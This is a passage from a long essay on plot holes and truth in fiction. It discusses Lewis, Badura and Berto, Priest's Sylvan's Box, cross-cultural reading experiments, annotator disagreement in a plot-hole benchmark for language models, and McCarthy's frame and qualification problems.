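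Like the first definition, this one marks both sides of a contradiction without showing which is wrong. If the reader assumes that Dr Watson has only one wound, the passage that puts it in his shoulder and the passage that puts it in his leg both count as errors. Sclar and colleagues don't have to choose in their own tests, because they altered the later parts of each story to contradict the opening and so know which sentence is wrong. In other stories, order is a poor guide, because a novelist who has a better idea in chapter ten may well decide to change chapter one.

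Watson may have been hit twice, in which case neither passage is wrong. The definition cannot show this, because it only checks the assumption of a single wound against a story with one of the wounds removed. It fails on the ghost example for the same reason.

Suppose a householder tells a burglar that he has a gun in his pocket, but the narrator has already said the pocket is empty. The two statements conflict, but the story world is consistent because the man only *says* he has a gun. The definition handles this correctly if F contains the statement that he says he has a gun, but not if F contains the statement that he has one. Someone has to decide which statement belongs in F before applying the definition.

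Readers use background knowledge even to decide what a story's propositions are. Badura (2016), in *Truth in Fiction via Non-Standard Belief Revision*, notes that a sentence can appear in a story as irony, as a character's words, or only after an "if". Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, discusses a song in which a stockman called Ugly Dave boasts of his riding, whipping and shearing until he is "duke of every blasted thing". It is true in the song that Dave is lying, and listeners know this because they know how people boast.

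### Three ways to respond to a clash

A reader who notices a clash can reject one of the statements, drop a background belief for the length of the story, or add an assumption that removes the clash. In the blossom example, the reader can decide that the author made a mistake, accept that trees in this story flower in October, or suppose that the road is lined with horse chestnuts flowering out of season after a hard summer. A clash that meets the definition is an error only if rejecting the statement is the best of these responses.

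Probability doesn't decide whether readers accept an event or treat it as a mistake. A ghost is much less probable than a second flowering of chestnuts, yet readers accept the ghost and not the blossom. The ghost changes what the novel was about, and nobody writes a ghost into a last line by accident. Ryan suggests a simple test for plot devices that strain belief: was the effect worth the strain, and could the author have achieved it with less? The blossom adds nothing to the story, and the author could have avoided it by leaving out one adjective.

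Maier and Semeijn's *Extracting fictional truth from unreliable sources* uses a ranking to decide between the first two responses. In their account, the reader starts with a temporary copy of what she thinks she and the author both accept. She adds each sentence as she reads it, and if the result is inconsistent, she removes the lowest-ranked items until it is consistent again. In fiction the text normally ranks highest. Robert Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land* opens with a Martian named Smith, so the reader removes the belief that Mars is uninhabited. She returns to that belief when she closes the book, because she removed it only from the copy.

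The ranking depends on genre. Readers of *A Christmas Carol* believe that Scrooge sees a real phantom, but if the narrator called London the capital of France, they would think the narrator was confused. Maier and Semeijn expect that readers of the detective novel *A Study in Scarlet* would doubt Watson if he reported a phantom or made the same claim about London.

This describes well what readers do, but it doesn't explain why they rank things as they do. The procedure also works mainly by removing things, and it has no step where readers invent a fact that would let them keep everything.

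A reader can reject a statement in a story without thinking the author made a mistake. In *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck complains that before supper the widow Douglas would lower her head and "grumble a little over the victuals". Readers who know about saying grace trust that knowledge more than they trust Huck. On Maier and Semeijn's account, they replace the claim that the widow was complaining about the food with the weaker claim that Huck thinks she was. They keep the bowed head and the muttering, and conclude that she was praying, which Huck never mentions. Huck is an *unreliable narrator*, and Twain intended the clash as a joke. In Nabokov's *The Eye*, another of Badura's cases, the narrator says that he is dead but turns out to be alive.

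Readers also reject some statements that they can't attribute to a character. Maier and Semeijn discuss a short story about a girl who pours bleach into her father's fish tank to get back at him. The story ends with the claim that this was a good thing because he was annoying. Many readers accept that the girl did this, but refuse to accept that it was good, even within the story.

### Harmless and unbridgeable holes

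Ryan calls the hole in *Citizen Kane* relatively harmless for two reasons. First, it would have been easy to fix, since a servant could have heard Kane say "Rosebud" several hours before he died alone. Second, only one of the two clashing facts matters to the plot. The reporters need the word, but nothing later depends on Kane's lonely death. It is a comment on his life, and the film could lose it without much damage.

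The plot holes that Ryan calls unbridgeable come from characters whose decisions defy common sense. If Little Red Riding Hood's wolf is really hungry, he risks losing her to another wolf by waiting to eat her. Ryan finds the reason for his delay outside the story. The storyteller wanted the scene with the wolf in the grandmother's bed and worked backwards to the delay it required.

"Unbridgeable" is too strong for the wolf, because the Grimms bridged the hole by having him think about eating both the girl and her grandmother. *The Da Vinci Code* is a better example. A professor and a cryptologist escape from the French police in a series of stunts that could easily kill them, although there is no solid evidence against them and running away makes them look guilty. Dan Brown gives reasons for this, such as the policeman in charge wanting a promotion and the professor hoping to reach the American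 embassy. Ryan finds these reasons unconvincing and complains that the novel treats the French police as if they served a dictatorship. The hole can therefore be bridged, but only by assuming something as hard to believe as the original behaviour.

The two labels therefore describe different things. A hole is harmless if little of the plot depends on it, and unbridgeable if every repair is bad. The Lake Wissota hole is both, because there is no good explanation for the dam being five years early, but the plot doesn't need one, since Jack could have fished anywhere.

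A bridging assumption can also be very improbable and still be the best response. In Alphonse Allais's comic tale "Un drame bien parisien", a married couple, Raoul and Marguerite, each receive an anonymous letter about the other's plans to attend a costume ball, Raoul as a Templar and Marguerite as a Pirogue, a kind of canoe. Both make excuses to stay away. At the ball, a Templar and a Pirogue slip off together, take off their masks and are astonished. He is not Raoul and she is not Marguerite, but if they are strangers, it is unclear why they are surprised.

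Ryan answers that Raoul had planned to go as a Templar and meet a mistress dressed as a Pirogue, while Marguerite had planned to go as a Pirogue and meet a lover dressed as a Templar. After the letters, each stayed at home for fear of picking up the wrong person, so the mistress and the lover found each other. The Italian novelist and critic Umberto Eco rejected this solution because the tale never mentions any lovers. He read the tale as a trap for readers who assume that the masked pair must be the married couple. Ryan replies that readers should accept absurdity only as a last resort, and that the tale already has a matching pair of letters and a matching pair of excuses. Her solution is better because it explains why both masked figures are surprised, and because it fits the coincidences found throughout the tale.

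### Watson's wound in fragments

Sometimes no bridging assumption will work, because the story's own statements contradict each other. Lewis's analyses then break down, because there are no worlds where someone tells the story as known fact. Under Analysis 0, everything is then true in the story, because a claim about every member of an empty set is always true. Analysis 1 gives the same result even though it asks for *some* suitable world, because, as Badura sets it out, an extra clause makes every claim "vacuously true" when there are no such worlds. So if the Holmes stories contradict each other about where Watson's wound is, it is true in them that Holmes is a Martian. All inconsistent stories would also have the same content.

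To prevent this, Lewis cuts an inconsistent story into consistent fragments and works out what is true in each. He first proposed the *method of intersection*, which counts a claim as true in the whole story if it is true in every fragment. In the postscripts he prefers the *method of union*, which requires it to be true in only one. In Watson's case, one fragment gives him a single wound in the shoulder and the other a single wound in the leg.

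| Claim | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|
| The wound is in his shoulder | Not true | True |
| The wound is in his leg | Not true | True |
| The wound is in his shoulder or his leg | True | True |
| He has exactly one wound | True | True |
| He has a wound in the shoulder and another in the leg | Not true | Not true |

Intersection, the cautious method, keeps what is true in the story consistent and makes all of its logical consequences true too. But then neither location is true in the story, even though Conan Doyle wrote both down, and Lewis came to think this lost too much. Union keeps everything the story explicitly says, but readers can no longer make even the simplest inference, from two separate truths to their conjunction. Lewis accepted that, and added that we can keep both methods as two senses of "true in the story".

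The results in the table depend on how one divides the stories into fragments. The three claims are that Watson has a shoulder wound, that he has a leg wound, and that he has only one wound. Any two of these are consistent, so a third fragment could include both wounds and omit the claim that there is only one. If that fragment counted, union would make it true that Watson has two wounds, which Lewis denies. Lewis can avoid this result because he prefers fragments that follow a story's obvious divisions. His example is Isaac Asimov's *The End of Eternity*, which he believes changes its conception of time travel partway through, so the book without its last chapters might make a good fragment. The division between the two Holmes novels is also obvious.

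Lewis also takes as given that Watson has only one wound. If readers merely assume this, his ordinary analyses apply after all, and they imply that Watson was wounded twice.

### An empty box with something in it

Both methods suit accidental contradictions, but the philosopher Graham Priest (1997) wrote *Sylvan's Box*, a short story with ten philosophical morals attached, to show that these methods fail when the contradiction is deliberate. The narrator, also called Graham Priest, visits the farmhouse of his late friend Richard Sylvan, a logician, to help sort his papers. He finds a small cardboard box labelled "Impossible Object". The box is completely empty and also has a wooden figurine fixed to the bottom. He suspects a trick of the light, so he looks again and feels inside. Nick, who is also sorting the papers, looks too and is just as shaken. They decide to keep the discovery secret.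 In the last scene, Nick buries the box and the narrator drives away with it in his car.

Under the definition in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, the figurine is a continuity error because the rest of the description establishes that the box is empty. Lewis's methods, which divide the story into consistent fragments, do little better. Under intersection, it is true neither that the box is empty nor that it holds a figurine. Under union, each claim is true separately, but it is not true that the box is both empty and occupied. In each fragment, the characters are therefore staring in horror at something ordinary. Priest objects that they were astonished by the combination, which every fragment leaves out.

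Lewis had allowed that his approach might not work in the hardest cases, which he thought were meant to defy attempts to work out what is true in them. *Sylvan's Box* is not hard in that way. Priest follows the story with a comprehension test, and the answers are easy. The visit took place in Australia, the answer to whether the box was empty is "Yes and no", and nobody shot it off to the moon. Readers infer a good deal that the story leaves unstated, and the contradiction does not spread to the rest of it. Ryan compares stories of this type, including Kafka's "Metamorphosis", to Swiss cheese, with clearly marked holes where reason fails and solid matter around them.

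The story can be read consistently if, as Nolan (2007) suggests in *A Consistent Reading of "Sylvan's Box"*, the narrator only *believes* he has found an impossible object. He has spent the day reading about contradictions, and the box or some derangement then leads him to the false belief. On this reading, his shock and his account of the ending make sense. The reading also helps Lewis's methods explain the astonishment, if the two men share the false belief in every fragment and the fragments differ only over what is really in the box.

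Badura and Berto find this hard to reconcile with the narrator's careful checks, since everything else looks normal to him, and his sense of touch and his companion both confirm what he sees. Nolan doesn't insist on it either. He accepts that there are impossible stories and is happy to prefer the reading on which the box really is contradictory. But he then has to explain why readers trust the narrator. Unreliable narrators usually reveal themselves by contradicting themselves or saying something incredible. In *Lolita*, for example, Humbert Humbert reports that the girl loves him, but he describes her behaving like someone terrified and trying to escape. The narrator of *Sylvan's Box* contradicts himself and says incredible things, yet most readers still believe him. One explanation Nolan considers is that readers suspect a narrator when doing so makes for a better story.

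### Badura and Berto's alternative

Badura and Berto keep the outline of Lewis's Analysis 2 but add *impossible worlds* to the possible ones. At a possible world, every sentence is either true or false, and the truth of a complex sentence depends on its parts. At an impossible world, a sentence can be true, false, both or neither, and each complex sentence gets its value directly rather than from its parts. "The box is empty and not empty" can therefore be true at a world where "someone shot the box to the moon" is not. They assume that for any two sentences, there is an impossible world where the first is true and the second is not.

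Each reader ranks all the worlds by plausibility and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. While reading, the reader revises this ranking, but only in make-believe. After the reader reads a sentence A, every world where A is true moves ahead of every world where it isn't, and the order within each group stays the same. Logicians call this a *soft upgrade*. The reader keeps a record of the old ranking and returns to it after putting the book down.

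Let F be the conjunction of everything that the story explicitly conveys. Then

A is true in the story if and only if A is true at every world that is most plausible after an upgrade with F.

The formula in their paper differs slightly from the version given here. It selects the best worlds only from those where all the community's common beliefs are true. Taken literally, this would wrongly make every common belief true in every story, including, in a ghost story, the belief that ghosts don't exist. In their explanation in words, readers adjust their beliefs to fit the story, which matches the version here.

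The ghost on the last page can be modelled with three worlds. In the first, there is no ghost at the window. In the second, there is a ghost and everything else is as usual. In the third, there is a ghost and objects fall upwards. The reader first ranks these worlds in that order, from most to least plausible. The last line moves the second and third ahead of the first, so the second is now the most plausible. The reader therefore believes that the novel has a ghost in it and that objects still fall downwards.

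*Sylvan's Box* works the same way. Before the box appears, the most plausible world is a consistent one. A world where the box is both empty and occupied is less plausible, and a world where someone also shoots it to the moon is less plausible still. Once the box appears, both impossible worlds become more plausible than the consistent one but keep their relative order. It is then true in the story that the box is empty and occupied, but not true that someone shot it to the moon.

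So the theory handles the ghost and the deliberate contradiction, which neither the definition nor Lewis's fragments can handle. It helps less with the bluff, because Badura and Berto assume a reliable narrator and leave irony and metaphor to a theory of communication, which has to deal with them before anything enters F. The householder's gun stays out of the story only because someone has already kept it out of F.

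Their use of impossible worlds also makes the logic very weak. Any inference can fail if a suitably odd world is among the best ones. Even if the whole text is true, concluding that one of its sentences is true requires an extra assumption about that story. They suggest restrictions, such as ranking worlds where a sentence is both true and false below worlds where it is only true, but leave them out for simplicity.

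The theory doesn't detect mistakes. As on Lewis's analyses, the blossom means that in the story, trees near Flanders flower in October. If F includes both locations Watson gives for his wound, and also that he has only one wound, the best worlds are impossible ones where one wound is in two places. Badura and Berto mention two ways to treat such accidents. A reader can delete some of the statements, or keep them all and block the inferences that cause trouble. They don't explain how to choose, or how to tell an accidental contradiction from a deliberate one. In these two cases, the characters' reactions help somewhat. The narrator of *Sylvan's Box* looks twice, puts his hand in and shows the box to Nick, but nobody in the Holmes stories notices that the wound has moved.

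## Whose beliefs decide whether a story is consistent?

Friend takes a story's unstated facts from reality, Lewis's Analysis 2 takes them from the beliefs of the community where the story arose, and the second definition in *Finding Flawed Fictions* takes them from the reader's beliefs. The choice makes no difference in the example of the blossom near Flanders, because people knew as much about trees in October during the First World War as they do now. It matters more for stories that are old or come from far away.

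### The Sun in a medieval tale

Badura and Berto mention a medieval tale that never states that the Sun goes round the Earth. Nearly everyone believed this at the time, so Analysis 2 makes it true in the tale. To see how that could affect a contradiction, suppose that a saint in the tale prays for more daylight, and the Sun stands still in the sky for an hour. Some knights go on drinking at a table outdoors, and not a cup stirs. A modern reader could argue as follows:

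1. The Sun stopped moving across the sky. (stated)
2. The Sun seems to move because the Earth turns. (unstated)
3. So the Earth stopped turning. (from 1 and 2)
4. When the ground suddenly stops, loose objects on it keep moving. (unstated)
5. So the cups flew off the table. (from 3 and 4)
6. The cups did not stir. (stated)

In northern Europe the ground moves at roughly 1,000 kilometres an hour, so the cups would have been thrown a long way. But a medieval listener would replace line 2 with the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth, and then line 3 doesn't follow. For that listener, the tale contains a miracle but no contradiction. Analysis 2 gives the same result. Under the definition in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, the undisturbed cups are an error for a modern reader but not for a medieval one.

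Most modern readers would probably side with the medieval listener and accept the old astronomy for the length of the story. *A Pragmatic Framework for Truth in Fiction* (Bonomi and Zucchi, 2003) uses a similar example from Walton to argue against relying on the facts. In a society where people believe the Earth is flat, someone tells a story about bold sailors who go far out to sea, where they could fall off the edge. If the facts supply the background, the sailors were never in danger of falling off, and the story is ruined.

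Friend replies that readers turn to a society's beliefs only when they can't otherwise make sense of some part of the story, and only for that part. This gives a sensible result for both the sailors and the cups. But it means a modern reader has to notice the clash first, and then ask whether the original audience would have seen one.

Even in a make-believe game with two players, people disagree about whether the facts or the players' shared beliefs decide what happens in the story. Merel Semeijn gives an example in *Common Belief and Make-believe*, a paper in the proceedings of the European Society for Aesthetics (2023). Gregory and Eric pretend that the tree stumps in a garden are bears. Some imaginary ducklings are about to walk past, so the boys must first paralyse every bear by touching it. They touch all the stumps they can see, congratulate each other and stop playing. They never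 find out about another stump behind a bush. On Walton's theory, that stump is a bear whether or not anyone knows about it, and it kills the ducklings. Semeijn explores a version of the theory in which a stump counts as a bear only if the players share the belief that it is there, so the ducklings survive. Some theorists have told her that they have no trouble accepting that the ducklings die, but most people she has asked, including theorists, are at least somewhat unsure.

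### Kurt's novel

A community's prejudices are a harder problem for Analysis 2 than its beliefs about astronomy. Bonomi and Zucchi imagine a novel from Nazi Germany that has a Jewish composer as a minor character and expresses no racist views. If the author's community openly shared the belief that Jews were an inferior race, Analysis 2 implies that it is true in the novel that the composer belongs to an inferior race. One could answer that this belief was not close to universal in Germany. Bonomi and Zucchi reply that even if everyone had held it, the novel would not have become racist.

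In Badura and Berto's version, the author is Kurt, who opposes the regime. His main character, Shlomi, is Jewish, and the antagonist, Becker, is a Nazi. Under Analysis 2, Shlomi is the lesser human being of the two in the story, the opposite of what Kurt thinks. Suppose Kurt writes, once, that Shlomi is any man's equal. If we apply the second definition in *Finding Flawed Fictions* using the community's beliefs, that sentence counts as a continuity error.

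The problem does not seem limited to morality, where Walton thought readers are less willing than elsewhere to let a story's world differ from reality. Bonomi and Zucchi give a second example, from the philosopher Paolo Casalegno, about a novelist called K. Almost everyone in K's society believes in God, and almost everyone knows that K does not. K's novel never raises the question. It seems wrong to say that God exists in the novel merely because most people around K are believers. Bonomi and Zucchi also give a version with trolls in place of God, for readers who consider belief in God a moral matter.

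Their remedy is to use the author's public beliefs, meaning those that people in the author's community generally know. This excludes private beliefs, so, as Lewis noted, if Conan Doyle had secretly believed in purple gnomes, there would still be none in the Holmes stories. Readers first trust the narrator, unless the story gives them a reason not to, then apply the conventions of the genre, and only then use the author's beliefs. K can therefore write a fairy tale with trolls without believing in them.

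In *On the generation of content*, Zucchi (2021) extends Lewis's account with a general principle for both fiction and non-fiction. Zucchi builds on the idea that people in a conversation rely on shared assumptions, and treats an author and an audience as taking part in such an exchange.

The remedy works less well for Kurt than it first seems. As an opponent of the regime, he had good reason to hide his opinions, and hidden opinions don't count. It is still not true in the novel that Shlomi is inferior, because Kurt doesn't believe it, but it isn't true that Shlomi is equal either. Also, if a well-known racist wrote a harmless novel about gardening, his public beliefs would presumably become true in it.

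Friend has other objections to limiting what is true in a story to what its author could have believed or intended. In *Candide*, Voltaire uses the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 as evidence against the idea that this is the best of all possible worlds. He couldn't have had later, more destructive earthquakes in mind, but they may well affect how readers judge his argument. Near the end of *Huckleberry Finn*, the escaped slave Jim becomes a comic figure, and Twain apparently expected his audience to laugh. Readers today may instead imagine that Jim is inwardly suffering, and Friend thinks a theory of truth in stories shouldn't rule that out.

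### Ranking the readers

Badura and Berto offer two replies to the Kurt objection. One gives the author's beliefs more weight than anyone else's, and the other uses the beliefs of the community that now reads the book.

The first reply comes from the problem of combining readers' plausibility rankings into one for the group, which their theory requires. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet all the conditions on a short, reasonable list, including that no single person dictates the result. Badura and Berto give up that condition. They put the members of the group in order, with the author first and perhaps literary experts next. When the group compares two worlds, it follows the author's ranking. If the author finds the worlds equally plausible, it follows the second person's, and so on. Kurt therefore overrules all his neighbours, even if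 he never told them what he thought.

Badura and Berto also say that if today's readers disagree about something a story doesn't state, it is undecided in the story. But this doesn't follow from their way of combining rankings, because the highest-placed person with a preference settles the matter, however many others disagree. It stays undecided only when nobody has a preference.

Their second reply seems closer to what careful readers do. Readers today can learn what the first audience believed, then accept some of those beliefs while reading the story and reject the rest. They can accept that the Sun goes round the Earth in the medieval tale without accepting that Shlomi is inferior. The table compares the candidates as if each one alone supplied the background.

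| Claim that the story leaves unstated | The facts | Community of origin | Author's publicly known beliefs | Readers today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun goes round the Earth (medieval tale) | False | True | True, if the author agreed | True only if they borrow the old belief |
| Ships can fall off the edge of the Earth (sailors' yarn) | False | True | True | True only if they borrow the old belief |
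| Shlomi is a lesser human being (Kurt's novel) | False | True | False if people knew Kurt's views, otherwise open | False |
| Trolls exist (realistic novel by a known sceptic) | False | True | False | False |

The last column gives the most natural answers because readers can choose what to borrow, but the theory gives no rule for choosing. Bonomi and Zucchi also point out that, under a version of their own proposal based on what people now think the author believed, what is true in a story can change after its author is dead. If people became convinced that Conan Doyle thought the Earth was flat, it would no longer be true in *A Study in Scarlet* that the Earth is round.

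Badura and Berto see a dilemma about what makes something true in a story. If readers decide it by interpreting the story, that doesn't explain why reading feels like finding things out. If the facts are already there to be found, two equally good interpretations can still contradict each other, and nobody can tell which is right.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2022), in *Elusive Fictional Truth*, accept that some of these truths change. In their view, many things are true in a story by default because readers ignore the alternatives. A character who sits down to write a letter does so with his hands, although some people write with their feet and others dictate. A character's parent is often a biological parent by default, because readers tend not to think of adoption. A critic, a casting decision or the decline of a stereotype can bring the ignored possibility to readers' attention, and the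 default then no longer holds.

If this is right, the same text can have a plot hole for one reader and not for another. Suppose a novel mentions that a girl has blood type AB and that both her parents are type O, which is practically impossible if they are her biological parents. A reader who never thinks of adoption will see a mistake, while one who grew up among adopted children may assume the girl is adopted and see no contradiction.

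### Two weddings

Two people living at the same time can also bring different beliefs to the same text. Steffensen, Jogdeo and Anderson tested this in *A cross-cultural perspective on reading comprehension* (1978; published in a journal in 1979). Adults from the United States and India each read two letters, one about an American wedding and one about an Indian wedding. After each letter, they did another task to clear their short-term memory, then wrote down the letter as exactly as they could.

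According to the summary in *Register, Cohesion, and Cross-Cultural Reading Comprehension* (Steffensen, 1981), both groups read the letter from their own culture faster and correctly recalled significantly more of it. They also added more details that were not in the text but fitted the culture. With the foreign letter, they made more errors that seriously distorted the content, often by turning an unfamiliar custom into a familiar one.

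Each group read both letters, so the results can't simply mean that one letter was easier. Another 1978 experiment, by the psychologists Walter Kintsch and Edith Greene, found that American students summarised and retold European tales better than Native American ones. But it had no Native American readers for comparison, so the tales themselves could explain the difference.

Steffensen's analysis of the Indian letter shows how a reader might find a contradiction that isn't there. The letter mentions that "the marriage was arranged only a month ago" and that the bridegroom asked to see his fiancée before the wedding. An American who knows little about India may read "arranged" as it would apply to an American wedding. The bridegroom's request then makes little sense, since he would already know his fiancée. Steffensen suggests that this reader must either rethink the earlier sentence or lose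 the later one. Indian readers don't have this difficulty, because they recognise a traditional marriage in which the couple may never have met. This is her explanation of how the errors could arise, and the experiment did not measure it directly.

A second experiment found the same pattern when American and Australian Aboriginal women listened to two stories about illness, one based on Western beliefs and one on Aboriginal beliefs. The third, reported in *Cultural Schemata and Reading Comprehension* (Reynolds, Taylor, Steffensen and colleagues, 1981), tested pupils of about thirteen, all from the same country, on a passage about "sounding", a ritual exchange of insults common among Black teenagers in American cities. Black pupils from the inner city mostly understood that it was a verbal game, while white pupils from the countryside tended to read it as a fight. Where the passage described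 insults, known as "the dozens", flying back and forth, one white pupil recalled that "the fists were flying by the dozens".

Steffensen thinks the same thing happens with whole novels. In her account, British readers of Kingsley Amis's *Lucky Jim* see a conflict between social classes, while Americans see a clumsy young academic trying to keep his job. The American reading is coherent enough that nothing forces readers to give it up.

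These experiments tested memory and understanding, and nobody asked the readers to look for contradictions. But they show that readers supply different unstated facts, and two readers with different premises can disagree about whether the same story is consistent.

### How common is common sense?

All the definitions that refer to a community assume that its members agree about a good deal. Friend describes a relevant experiment by Deena Weisberg and Joshua Goodstein (2009), in which people read three stories, from realistic to very unrealistic. They then judged whether various real facts that the stories never mentioned, such as that two and two make four or that people have hearts, also held in them. For the realistic story, readers accepted about three quarters of the mathematical and scientific facts. For the other two, they still accepted about three quarters of the mathematical facts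 but only around half of the scientific ones. Friend takes this as evidence that readers start from reality. Even so, in about a quarter of their answers for the realistic story, readers did not accept facts that hardly anyone would dispute in real life.

Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts measured agreement about the real world in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024). They had 2,046 people rate 4,407 varied claims. For each claim they rated, people said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would. A claim scored highly if people agreed about it and knew that they agreed, which is close to Lewis's idea of an overt belief. Plainly worded, factual claims about everyday physical reality scored highest.

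Whiting and Watts then looked for beliefs that a whole group shares. They asked what fraction *q* of the claims a fraction *p* of the people would all accept. For example, if six in ten people all accepted the same tenth of the claims, *p* would be 0.6 and *q* 0.1. Lewis's community beliefs require *p* to be close to 1. Whiting and Watts found that only a small fraction of people agreed on more than a small fraction of the claims.

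This doesn't weaken the argument about October trees, which relies on the kind of plain physical fact that scored well. A varied set of claims will also include many that are more open to dispute than anything a reader needs to know for that scene. The result is more of a problem for plot holes about character, because whether a gentle knight could become vain, or a hungry wolf would wait for a better meal, depends on beliefs about how people and wolves behave, and readers probably share fewer of these.

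Language models don't provide a neutral standard either. In *Empirically evaluating commonsense intelligence in large language models with large-scale human judgments* (2025), Tuan Dung Nguyen, Watts and Whiting compared models of the time with human raters. Most models, treated as individual respondents, scored below the median person. When they used each model to simulate a population, the simulated people's agreement on the statements matched real people's only modestly. Smaller models with downloadable weights did better than larger commercial ones, so making a model more capable doesn't automatically bring it closer to what people believe.

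### When more raters don't help

Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski tested whether people disagree about textual entailment only because they are careless in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019). They collected about 50 ratings for each of roughly 500 pairs of sentences, using a sliding scale so that raters could express doubt. For about a fifth of the pairs, the ratings didn't gather around one value, and a model with two groups of raters described them better. An average rating for those pairs would describe an opinion that few raters held. Adding raters didn't remove the disagreement, as it would have if carelessness were the only cause, and neither did varying how much surrounding text the raters saw.

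Some disagreement comes from mistakes, and newer work tries to separate it from real disagreement. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), Leon Weber-Genzel, Siyao Peng, Marie-Catherine de Marneffe and Barbara Plank had annotators label 500 pairs again and explain every label, then judge whether the explanations were valid, including their own. An annotator who no longer accepts their own reason for a label probably made a mistake. If two annotators still accept their reasons for different labels, the disagreement is probably real. The same method would suit plot holes, because the explanations could show which unstated belief two readers disagree about.

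### Nineteen annotators and a greedy merchant

The plot-hole benchmark uses the votes of a few people to represent the reader's belief world in the definition. Sclar and colleagues hired 19 annotators through the online platform Prolific to check the errors the researchers had planted in the stories. All the annotators lived in the United Kingdom, the United States or Canada, had English as their main language and held at least an undergraduate degree. At least three annotators judged each story, and a majority vote decided the result.

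The stories come from a much wider area, including Ireland, Norway, India and Native North America. The researchers also chose annotators partly by how well they did on examples the researchers had already judged. This was a reasonable way to exclude people who were careless or might be using ChatGPT, but it could also exclude someone who disagreed because of different beliefs. The annotators are therefore a narrow group of readers, and some of their agreement may come from how they were selected.

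Sclar and colleagues checked whether the benchmark's answers were too rigid. The benchmark treats the unaltered stories as free of errors, but models sometimes reported errors in them. When human annotators reviewed these reports, a majority accepted 2 of 54 from GPT-4o-mini, 3 of 37 from GPT-4o, 8 of 37 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4 of 17 from o3-mini. The rates run from 4 to 24 per cent, though the higher ones rest on very few cases. The researchers left the accepted cases out of the final scores.

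An accepted report could mean that the model had found a real slip by the author, or that the model and the annotators shared a belief that the story's first audience didn't have. The votes don't distinguish between these cases because the annotators judged only whether an error was legitimate, not for which readers. The check also covers only stories in which a model had reported an error, so an original story could contain a hole that no model detected.

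One of the reports concerns an Indian tale in which a poor woman finds a pearl inside a fish and mistakes it for a pretty stone. A Bunniah, or merchant, offers her as much food and oil as she can carry, for many days, in exchange for the pearl. She carries home one load, but he never keeps the rest of his promise. GPT-4o reported a contradiction between the generous offer and the broken promise. Sclar and colleagues respond that people lie for gain and that the greedy Bunniah is a common stereotype in old texts.

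An audience that held the stereotype would have expected a trick as soon as the merchant spoke. Other readers learn at the end that he was "crafty, like all Bunniahs". The tale is consistent for both, because a dishonest man can make a generous offer, and readers can see that without believing anything about merchants in general. They can treat the remark about "all Bunniahs" as the narrator's prejudice.

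Another Indian tale in the benchmark has a very different Bunniah. His wife helps set a trap for him, a pit full of spikes, and his dog Kulloo rescues him. He takes his wife back, and she then talks him into killing the dog. If the community's stereotype were part of the background of every tale it told, this easily fooled merchant would be out of character.

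## Can the background knowledge be written down or given limits?

Two readers who disagree about a Bunniah can each state the belief behind their judgment, but stating in advance every belief a story might require is much harder. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", used an old puzzle to explain why.

Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river and find a rowing boat that seats two. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat them. How can all six get across? The expected answer is a sequence of eleven crossings.

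In the *Missionaries and Cannibals* part of a 1980 paper, McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and using a bridge. When you object that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the person replies that "they don't say there isn't a bridge". If you rule out bridges, he proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. If you give up and tell him the answer, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

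Nothing he suggests contradicts the puzzle. You could add a bridge and a leak in the boat to the text, and it would still be consistent. Yet most people assume, without noticing, that there is no bridge and that the boat is sound.

### Exceptions, and things that stay the same

McCarthy saw two gaps between the puzzle and its solution. First, the puzzle leaves out ordinary facts about boats, and even the fact that rowing across a river doesn't change the number of missionaries. Someone could perhaps write those facts down. The second gap is deeper, because those facts would not rule out the bridge, the leak or the sea monster. This is the *qualification problem*: almost every everyday rule has exceptions, and nobody can list them all.

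The rule about October trees has the same problem. Its exceptions include stressed horse chestnuts and trees decorated with paper flowers for a wedding.

The unchanged number of missionaries is an example of the *frame problem*, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A description of an action usually mentions only what the action changes. But in logic, we can't conclude that something stayed the same unless the premises imply it. With a hundred kinds of action and a thousand properties, someone might have to write a hundred thousand statements, such as that opening a door doesn't change its color.

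The philosopher Daniel Dennett saw this as more than a technical problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) recounts that he connected it with the human ability to select what matters, and illustrated it with a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out without considering that the bomb is on it too. A second robot is designed to consider the consequences of its actions, but the bomb goes off while it is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls.

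Many continuity errors depend on unstated facts about what stays the same. Conan Doyle never wrote that Watson's wound remained in his shoulder between the first novel and the second, but readers assume it because wounds don't move. Other errors depend on unstated facts about what changes. In *The Dark Knight Rises*, policemen trapped underground for months come out clean-shaven, though viewers know that beards grow unless someone shaves them.

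### Default rules and circumscription

In classical logic, a new premise never cancels an earlier conclusion. Everyday reasoning is *non-monotonic*, which means that new information can cancel a conclusion. In 1980 the Canadian computer scientist Raymond Reiter published a logic for this kind of reasoning. His default rules have the form

α : β / γ

A reasoner who accepts α may conclude γ, provided that β is consistent with everything else the reasoner accepts. A very short story shows how this works:

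1. At dusk, Ruth got into the rowing boat to fetch the doctor from the far bank.

One default rule might be

SetsOut(x) : Crosses(x) / Crosses(x)

In words, if someone sets out across a river and it is consistent to suppose that they get across, conclude that they do. Nothing in sentence 1 conflicts with Ruth's crossing, so the reader concludes that she reaches the far bank. Now add a sentence:

2. Her brother had taken the oars to the village that morning.

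Suppose the reader also accepts a strict rule that nobody crosses the river without oars. Ruth's crossing is then no longer consistent with what the reader accepts, so the default doesn't apply and the reader withdraws the conclusion that she crosses. Sentence 1 is still true, because she did get into the boat. The default doesn't list missing oars as an exception, and a leak or a sea monster could block it in the same way.

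But consider how the story might go on:

3. An hour later, Ruth knocked at the doctor's door.

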